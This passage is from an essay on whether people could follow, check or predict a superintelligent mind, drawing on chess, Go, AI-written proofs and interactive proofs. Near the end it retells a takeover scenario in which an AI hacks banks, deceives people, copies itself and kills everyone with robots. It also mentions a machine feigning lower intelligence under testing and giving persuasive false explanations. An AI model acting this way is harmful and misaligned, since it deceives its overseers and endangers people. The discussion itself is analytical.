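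In his lecture, Chomsky replies to Deutsch by accepting that the search for better explanations may be infinite, but he says an infinite search can still have limits. English contains infinitely many sentences, none of them Greek, and the whole numbers go on forever without including one half. People might likewise keep finding new explanations forever, but only of the kinds human minds can form. Deutsch could answer that English speakers can learn Greek, but the fact that an alphabet can write every word of one language still does not show that the human mind can form every explanation.

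A person could also simulate a thought without understanding it. The first four steps show at most that a person could work through a machine's computations by hand. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules for replying to Chinese messages. The replies make sense, but the person understands none of them. One participant in the LessWrong thread similarly says that, as a small child, they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of elementary logic, but would have had no idea what it was for and could not have worked it out again after forgetting it.

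A system needs so little to be a universal computer that universality can't be what separates us from chimpanzees. In 1996 the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin published a universal computer with only 22 rules. Each rule has the form "if you are in this state and see this symbol, write that one, move left or right, and change to that state". Chimpanzees have learned to put the numerals 1 to 19 in order, so perhaps a very patient trainer could teach one to apply 22 rules to coloured tokens. With enough tokens and time, that chimpanzee could simulate a physicist's brain, but like Vinge's fast dog, it still wouldn't understand quantum theory.

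Deutsch distinguishes running a program from creating an explanation, so the chimpanzee is not a counterexample to his view. But this distinction makes his conclusion depend on the fifth step, which no theorem supports. Human performance doesn't look all or nothing, since many people who can explain why a car won't start never manage to follow relativity. Deutsch can reply that they lacked time, teaching or interest, which may often be true but makes his claim very hard to test. His charge of supernaturalism also doesn't follow, because an explanation can be beyond one kind of mind without being beyond all minds, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees but not humans.

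### What pencils, instruments and colleagues add

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) reject a fixed ceiling, but they don't claim that people can understand everything. They think writers such as McGinn and Chomsky confuse two kinds of failure. In representational closure, people can never produce an accurate theory of some part of the world. In imaginative closure, they have the theory but can't grasp it intuitively. For example, mathematicians can work out that a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, but they probably can't picture one as they picture a cube.

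This distinction weakens McGinn's argument. His head spins at the thought of brains producing consciousness, but that is a failure of imagination, and physicists whose heads spin at quantum mechanics still make extremely accurate predictions with it. The distinction also helps settle the dispute over gravity, because Einstein gave physicists a better representation of it and Chomsky's complaint is mostly about imagination.

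Boudry and colleagues add that the limits of one unaided brain are a poor guide to what people can find out together. Instruments turn invisible ultraviolet light into pictures people can see, and computer models let them work out the climate, which nobody can do in their head. Probably no single physicist knows every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, although the scientific community does.

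They also imagine alien anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that humans would never understand curved space or quantum physics, because evolution had fitted their brains for medium-sized objects moving slowly under weak gravity. That prediction would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since. The story is a good warning against Wolpert's evolutionary argument, but the same report about chimpanzees would have been right. The aliens' mistake was to infer a species' prospects from what its ancestors needed, which is unreliable whether the conclusion is pessimistic or optimistic.

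Wolpert may still be right that tools only enlarge the abilities people already have. An ultraviolet camera helps because its users can see, and it is less clear what could help someone who lacked a concept. The best evidence that tools can do more comes from the training of physicists. Beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics and calculate even simple results. Experts often know roughly what to expect before they calculate, and feel that a wrong answer is wrong before they can say why. They develop this intuition through years of practice and a series of imperfect comparisons, such as with waves. Working through symbols without understanding them can therefore lead to understanding, at least for some people and some theories.

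Boudry and colleagues expect any limit on human understanding to be gradual. Each advance may take more effort than the last, with no point at which progress has to stop. They also want anyone who calls a problem permanently insoluble to show that no combination of tools could help. That is a reasonable demand to make of McGinn, who makes such a claim. Deutsch has just as much to prove, because his claim covers every possible explanation. Boudry and colleagues avoid that burden by granting that people may never fully comprehend some theories.

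### A hundred billion words

Imagine a machine that has a true explanation of why a certain design for an economy would fail. Every sentence is in plain English and uses concepts that people already have, but the explanation is a hundred billion words long. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, every day for sixty years would get through about 2.6 billion words, so reading the whole explanation would take about 38 such lifetimes.

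Some proofs are already too long for anyone to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle whether the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour could be the sides of a right-angled triangle, such as 3, 4 and 5. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes, which as ordinary text would take more than twelve thousand lifetimes to read. A mathematician can learn how the proof works in an afternoon but still have no idea why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number.

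Mathematics will never run out of short truths with enormously long proofs. Suppose there were a formula that took the length of any provable statement and gave a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether a statement had a proof by trying every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide this for every statement, so there is no such formula. Many of the long proofs will be too long for a machine as well, but the ones that matter here are too long only for people. How many of those there are depends on the subject as much as on the reader. *The nature of properly human mathematics* (2022) accordingly looks for the limits of human mathematics by estimating both people's intellectual capabilities and the complexity of what they investigate.

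A thousand readers could finish a hundred billion words in a little over two years, but whether they could understand the explanation together depends on how it is built. If it divides into chapters, each with a conclusion that fits on a page, they could, much as physicists together understand the Higgs boson. If every page instead depends on details scattered through all the others, as with the lamp whose rule involves every pair of 400 switches, no reader could tell the rest what their own part meant. The readers could confirm that each page followed from the others, but none of them would understand why the economy would fail.

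McGinn and Deutsch disagree about ceilings, but both would say that people could understand the explanation in this case in principle, though not in practice. People already have all the concepts in it, so they are not closed to it by McGinn's definition, and by Deutsch's they lack only time and memory. One of Deutsch's critics in the LessWrong thread rejects the distinction between principle and practice, arguing that a limit on memory also limits which theories a mind can entertain, so no finite mind is universal.

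Deutsch could reply that people might one day extend their own brains and read the explanation easily. Another participant in the thread accepts this but points out that the extended person could not come back and explain it to the original one. Also, if the universality claim allows people to add any amount of new brain, chimpanzees could become universal in the same way, and the claim would no longer distinguish humans from chimpanzees. The claim applies to humans as they are only if it limits them to tools like notebooks, computers and colleagues.

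The distinction between a practical ceiling and an absolute one matters less at first to people who have to deal with a superintelligence than it does to philosophers. An official who must accept or reject its economic plan by Friday can't wait 38 lifetimes to understand the explanation, and would be in the same position if it used a concept humans could never form. A practical ceiling is enough to support the narrower conclusion that people might not know how a superintelligence would achieve something.

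Over a longer period, an explanation that is too long turns out to be very different from a concept that people could never form. The official can ask about any page of the explanation and understand the answer. Other people can look for a shorter version, and they sometimes find one. New notation and better concepts, for example, turned calculus from a specialist's subject into one that schools teach to teenagers. None of this would help with a concept that people could never form. Urban's claim that a machine could spend years failing to teach us "the simplest inkling" requires such a concept, and an explanation that is merely too long isn't enough to support it.

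### One known barrier

The barrier between chimpanzees and humans fits two accounts of minds. Each large step in intelligence may bring a new barrier, as Urban thinks, or there may be a single threshold, which humans have crossed. Boudry and colleagues suggest the second possibility by comparing minds to computers. An adding machine has rigid limits even with better gears, while a universal computer can perform any computation if it has the resources. Other animals might be like adding machines and humans like universal computers. Calculating machines improved in many ways before the universal computer, but later computers have added only speed and memory.

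A small calculation shows how much evidence chimpanzees provide about whether human understanding has a ceiling. Suppose someone gives equal credence to three hypotheses, then learns for certain that chimpanzees meet a barrier.

| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of a chimpanzee barrier | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A barrier at every large step | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| One barrier, between chimpanzees and humans | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
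| No barriers | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison with chimpanzees gives some support to both Urban's hypothesis and the single-threshold hypothesis. Both predict that chimpanzees fail to understand us, so the probability of each rises from a third to a half. More evidence of that failure, however good, would leave the two equally probable.

Language is the obvious candidate for a threshold that a species crosses once. People can ask about whatever they don't follow, so we can expect a machine to explain far more to us than we can explain to a chimpanzee.

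Even so, the machine might not be able to explain everything. Nagel's nine-year-olds also have language, so if a species like them is possible, a species can cross the threshold and still be limited in what it can understand. Some chimpanzees have also learned to use symbols, so there may be no single point at which the limits on understanding disappear.

To separate the two hypotheses, we would need a case in which another mind understands something and tries to explain it, but people with time, tools and good teaching still can't follow. Consciousness isn't such a case, because no other mind is known to have explained it. Ant navigation isn't one either, because biologists understand a good deal of it and ants can't teach. For most of history nobody could look for such a case, because humans knew of no mind that could explain more than they could.

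## Whether people can follow, check or predict a stronger mind

People can now look for such a case because computer programs have overtaken them in several fields. Chess and Go programs have beaten the best humans for years, and in 2026 announcements began to appear of AI proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. None of these programs is a superintelligence, since each is far ahead of people at some things and behind at others. But they are the closest thing we have to a machine on a higher step, and people have tried to learn from them.

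When Urban says that we could never comprehend such a machine, he runs together four different failures. People might be unable to:

1. discover what the machine has discovered,
2. follow an explanation of it,
3. check that it is correct, or
4. predict what the machine will do, or how things will turn out.

Someone can fail at one of these and succeed at another. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. A patient may follow a doctor's explanation of a new drug but have no way to check it. An airline passenger can predict that the plane will land in Lisbon without following anything the autopilot does. Urban infers from the chimpanzee and the skyscraper that we would fail in all four ways with a superintelligence.

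### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players lacked and teach them to some of the world's best players.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared the activity inside its neural network along the line of play it rated best and along several it rated worse. They searched for a set of weights, most of them zero, that gave the best line a higher weighted total of this activity than the others at every step. They treated each such set as a candidate concept. To pass their tests, a concept had to help a second program play better after seeing examples of it, and had to carry information found in AlphaZero's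 games but not in human games.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, gives an example. White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This slow plan gives Black time to recover, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

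Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, first tried puzzles based on a few of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's play in those puzzles and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
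| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but there were few puzzles, and the smallest gain was about one more correct answer in sixteen. No comparison group did the puzzles without the teaching, so some of the improvement could have come from warming up or from easier puzzles at the end. A player might also pick up AlphaZero's style well enough to match its moves without knowing the reasons for them. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood the plans, though they still missed about half of the new puzzles.

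For the repetition premise, how the researchers chose the concepts matters more than the sample size. They discarded any concept that a second program could not learn from examples, so the grandmasters never saw the ones hardest to teach. The remaining concepts tended to combine familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, which is easier to learn than something wholly new. The study is good evidence that people can learn some of what a stronger player knows, but it doesn't show how much.

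Other studies disagree about how closely a chess program's internal representations match human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of AlphaZero's representations correspond to human chess concepts, although it had not been taught any. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. It detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength.

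A defender of the staircase would expect a stronger player to go beyond human concepts in this way, but people may still be able to learn the new ones. Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero's late layers, where its games seemed to contain more than human games did, and the grandmasters apparently learned some of them.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It compares play before and after 2016–2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other superhuman programs appeared.

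To score each move, the researchers used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to find the move it would have played and estimate each choice's chance of winning. If KataGo's move would win 55 per cent of the time and the professional's 52 per cent, the professional's move scores 100 − (55 − 52) = 97.

The quality of play had hardly changed in 66 years, and then it rose sharply. Moves that first took a game into a sequence nobody had played before improved by about 1.1 points, while all other moves improved by about 0.6. Professionals used to lose 0.6 points on average when they departed from known play, but after the programs arrived they lost only 0.1. They also began to depart from it earlier in the game.

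Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for that. About 60 per cent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. By move 21, almost every game had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet play between moves 21 and 50 also improved. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's line. Memory alone can't explain these gains, because the players had no memorised answer to use.

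The study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, since every professional went through the same change at the same time. But a jump after 66 flat years would be a remarkable coincidence. It is less clear what the players understood. A Go program shows a move and estimates who is winning, but doesn't explain why the move is good. Professionals may have developed a feel for good moves that they couldn't put into words, and the programs still beat them easily.

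Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with Urban's picture, in which a much stronger mind could spend years trying to teach us and fail. The Go programs improved the play of the world's best players within a few years, though nobody had designed them to teach.

### The October manuscripts

In mathematics, a stronger mind can show why its answer is right, because a proof is supposed to give the reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to put it into a form a computer could check.

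On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant. One of them concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the field's highest honour.

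If the proofs are right, the model discovered a great deal that mathematicians had not. Some mathematicians think it also came up with some of the questions, because they doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this. But the mathematicians understood the questions once they saw them, so even if the model posed them, they are not like the tools of thought Wolpert wrote about, which people can never have.

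Following the answers has been much harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Hector Pasten in Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than usual.

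These complaints are about bad writing, and a badly written proof can be unreadable even if its idea is simple. OpenAI itself called the manuscripts raw research data. Nobody has yet shown that any of them contains an idea a specialist could not learn from a good teacher. So the manuscripts are not yet evidence for Urban's repeated barriers over a single threshold. They could become such evidence if experts still could not understand them after clear rewriting and years of study.

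Checking is a separate task, and a computer can do much of it. Proofs written in the language Lean are precise enough for a program to verify each step. Infobae reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. The rest depend on human readers, and some had errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

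Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI revised another 14. The company says its own audit found the problems in the papers, though Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable but worries about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

A Lean check shows that a conclusion follows, so a reader who trusts it can be confident that a theorem is true without understanding why. But someone still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one people care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes how a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the accompanying Lean proof and found that the two didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI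 says its models may have found two distinct proofs, which would mean that the computer verified a different proof from the one mathematicians were struggling to read.

In late October OpenAI claimed three more results. One contradicts an assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain puzzles made of yes-or-no choices. According to Inc. Russia, three experts will check it, including two who helped formulate the assumption in 1999, and OpenAI has published the text and a Lean version. OpenAI also published a proof about waves. It withheld the third result, a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, because a committee of five physicists wants to be sure of it before releasing it, so nobody else can follow or check that proof yet.

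The speed of the machines is itself a problem. OpenAI says its average October result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, whereas experts often need months or years to review a major theorem. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports fears that mathematicians won't be able to build on the results. If they can't keep up, they could end up with a collection of reliable theorems that nobody understands, even though people could have understood each one given enough time.

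### Convincing a colour-blind verifier

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how someone can become sure that a claim is true without seeing why. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a much more powerful prover, which it doesn't have to trust. The verifier chooses its questions partly at random, so the prover can't prepare false answers to them all. The standard example uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind verifier.

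1. The balls look identical to the verifier, who holds one in each hand. The prover says that they differ.
2. The verifier puts both hands behind their back and tosses a coin that the prover cannot see. On heads the verifier swaps the balls, and on tails leaves them alone.
3. The verifier shows the balls again and asks whether they have changed places.
4. The two of them repeat this twenty times.

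A prover who can see the colours gets every answer right. If the balls were identical, the prover could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. The verifier becomes almost certain that the balls differ, but still doesn't know what red looks like. The verifier hasn't even learned that the balls differ in colour, since the prover might have been relying on a faint scratch.

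A verifier can check enormous sums in a similar way. In a small example, two switches, *x* and *y*, are each set to 0 or 1, and the formula is *f* = 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy*. The prover claims that the values of *f* for the four possible settings add up to 9.

The verifier first asks for the sum over *y*, with *x* left open. The honest answer is 7*x* + 1, which gives 1 when *x* is 0 and 8 when *x* is 1, and those add up to 9 as claimed. The verifier then picks a random number for *x*, say 5, which makes 7*x* + 1 equal 36, and asks for the formula in *y* alone. The honest answer is 16*y* + 10, which gives 10 when *y* is 0 and 26 when *y* is 1, and those add up to 36. Finally, the verifier picks a random *y*, say 3, which makes 16*y* + 10 equal 58. It then works out *f* directly and gets 10 + 3 + 45, which is also 58.

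A prover who falsely claimed a total of 10 would have to send a line different from the true one in the first round, and two different lines meet at no more than one point. If the verifier chooses from a million numbers, the false line will almost certainly give the wrong value at the chosen number. The prover then has to defend that value with another false line, and the last step exposes the lie. Four values are easy to add directly, but a formula of the same kind with 400 switches has about 10¹²⁰ values, and the verifier can check their total in only 400 rounds, with at most a 1 in 2,500 chance of missing a lie.

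In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that two classes of yes-or-no questions, IP and PSPACE, are the same, extending a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had developed. IP is the class of questions that a prover and verifier can settle by such a conversation, with only a tiny chance of error, if the verifier's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. These questions include which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

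The theorem counts against the idea that a wide enough gap between two minds must make checking impossible, since its prover has unlimited computing power and its verifier has very little. The verifier does need to understand the claim, ask questions and do arithmetic, which people can do but a chimpanzee couldn't.

However, the theorem doesn't make every claim checkable. A real machine has limited computing power, and if it can't work out who wins on a huge Hex board, it can't convince anyone that it has. The question must also have an exact mathematical form. Someone would have to replace "Will this economic plan make people better off?" with a formula, and the proof would then be only about the formula. As with the balls, a verifier can also become certain of the answer without getting any closer to understanding it.

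### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

Someone who can neither follow a stronger mind nor check its work may still be able to predict the outcome. Yudkowsky gives chess as an example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He can predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary opponent, even though he can't predict Kasparov's next move. If he could always predict the moves, he would play as well as Kasparov. Likewise, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city expects to get there without being able to predict the turns.

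Predicting a stronger player's moves can be much harder than predicting that it will win. In Shin and colleagues' data, professional Go players chose the same move as KataGo about 40 per cent of the time. If a professional could guess a program's next move that often, and each guess were independent, the chance of guessing ten moves in a row would be about one in 9,500. Yet a version of AlphaGo won all 60 online games it played against leading professionals around the start of 2017, so someone who barely knew the rules could have predicted the winner of the next one.

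To make predictions like this, the visitor has to know that the friend is heading for the airport, and the chess fan has to know that Kasparov wants to win and is the better player. Likewise, people could predict what a superintelligence would bring about only if they knew what it was trying to achieve and that neither its opponents nor the laws of physics could stop it.

Urban concludes that nobody can know what a superintelligence will do or "what the consequences will be for us", which rules out predicting the result as well as the moves. But the warning in the second half of his post depends on predicting results. He argues that a machine would keep the goal its makers gave it, protect itself, and gather whatever resources helped. Since people might switch it off and are made of atoms it could use, he thinks almost any superintelligence would be dangerous unless its designers had taken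 great care. If nobody could know the consequences, Urban would have no more reason to fear Turry, his note-writing machine, than to look forward to it.

Yudkowsky's point allows these forecasts, because Urban tells his readers what Turry's goal is. But Urban also describes the moves in Turry's plan, which the point does not allow. During an hour on the internet, Turry breaks into banks and power grids, tricks hundreds of people into helping it, and sends laboratories the DNA it needs to start building robots too small to see. It also stores copies of its code on other computers. A month later, the robots have multiplied until they cover the Earth, and they all release poison gas at once.

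Readers can easily follow Urban's plan for how Turry could send signals offline, so it can't be an example of something beyond human comprehension. The best defence of Urban is that he means it only as an illustration. A club player might point out that Kasparov could win by sacrificing a rook, and add that Kasparov will probably find something better. If the sacrifice works, that shows Kasparov has at least one way to win. Urban reasons the same way about Turry, since he offers one plan and adds that it would find better ones.

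This defence works only if the illustrated plan would succeed. The club player can test the sacrifice on a board, but nobody has built robots like Turry's, so the plan doesn't show that a machine could kill everyone, though a machine might have another way to do it. Even without the robots, the story still makes clear why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could be a threat.

### Beyond fixed rules and clear tests

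Defenders of the staircase can fairly object that chess, Go and mathematics are unusual because they have fixed rules and clear tests. A learner soon finds out whether a new idea works, and a false explanation leads to lost games or a proof that fails in Lean. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because a concept's usefulness is easier to judge there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. Most of what people would want or fear from a superintelligence is harder to test than a chess idea.

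An official who adopts a machine's economic plan can't run the same decade twice to see what would have happened without it. The results may take years to appear, other events will affect them, and people will disagree about what counts as success. In the meantime, a machine that is good at persuasion could give the official an explanation that is clear, satisfying and false. The official would feel they understood the plan just as well as if the explanation were true, and there would be no clear result, like a loss in a game, to show them otherwise.

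Predicting the result is also less useful outside games. It makes no difference to chess spectators how Kasparov wins, but people care a great deal about how a machine reaches its goal in the world. Urban gives the example of a machine that is asked to end hunger and does so by killing everyone. Someone who predicted only that the machine would succeed would be right, but would not have foreseen the deaths. So Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting the result and predicting the moves is less reassuring than it seems, unless people can specify the goal so well that every way of reaching it is acceptable.

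People can test whether something works without being able to explain it, even where there are no fixed rules. Aspirin went on sale in 1899 and patients could tell that it helped, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane's work in 1971. The official could similarly try the machine's plan in ten towns chosen at random from twenty and compare them with the other ten.

Trials of a plan can't reveal harm that takes longer than the trial to appear, or effects that occur only when the whole country adopts the plan. They also can't safely test a step that nobody can undo. Tests of the machine are less reliable if it can tell when people are testing it, as Turry could when it pretended to be less intelligent than it was.

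This objection succeeds against anyone who generalizes from chess and mathematics to everything else, but it supports a different claim from Urban's. Nobody can rerun a decade, so the machine couldn't fully test its plan either, and it might be wrong. Economists of equal ability already struggle to check one another's forecasts. The difficulty comes mainly from the subject, and would remain if the two minds were equally intelligent.

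A gap in ability makes it harder for an official to judge a machine's plan, because the machine may have excellent reasons for the plan but no way to demonstrate them before the official has to decide. The official could look at how the machine's earlier plans turned out. That record would be most useful if those plans were similar to this one and the machine had no reason to behave differently now that more was at stake.
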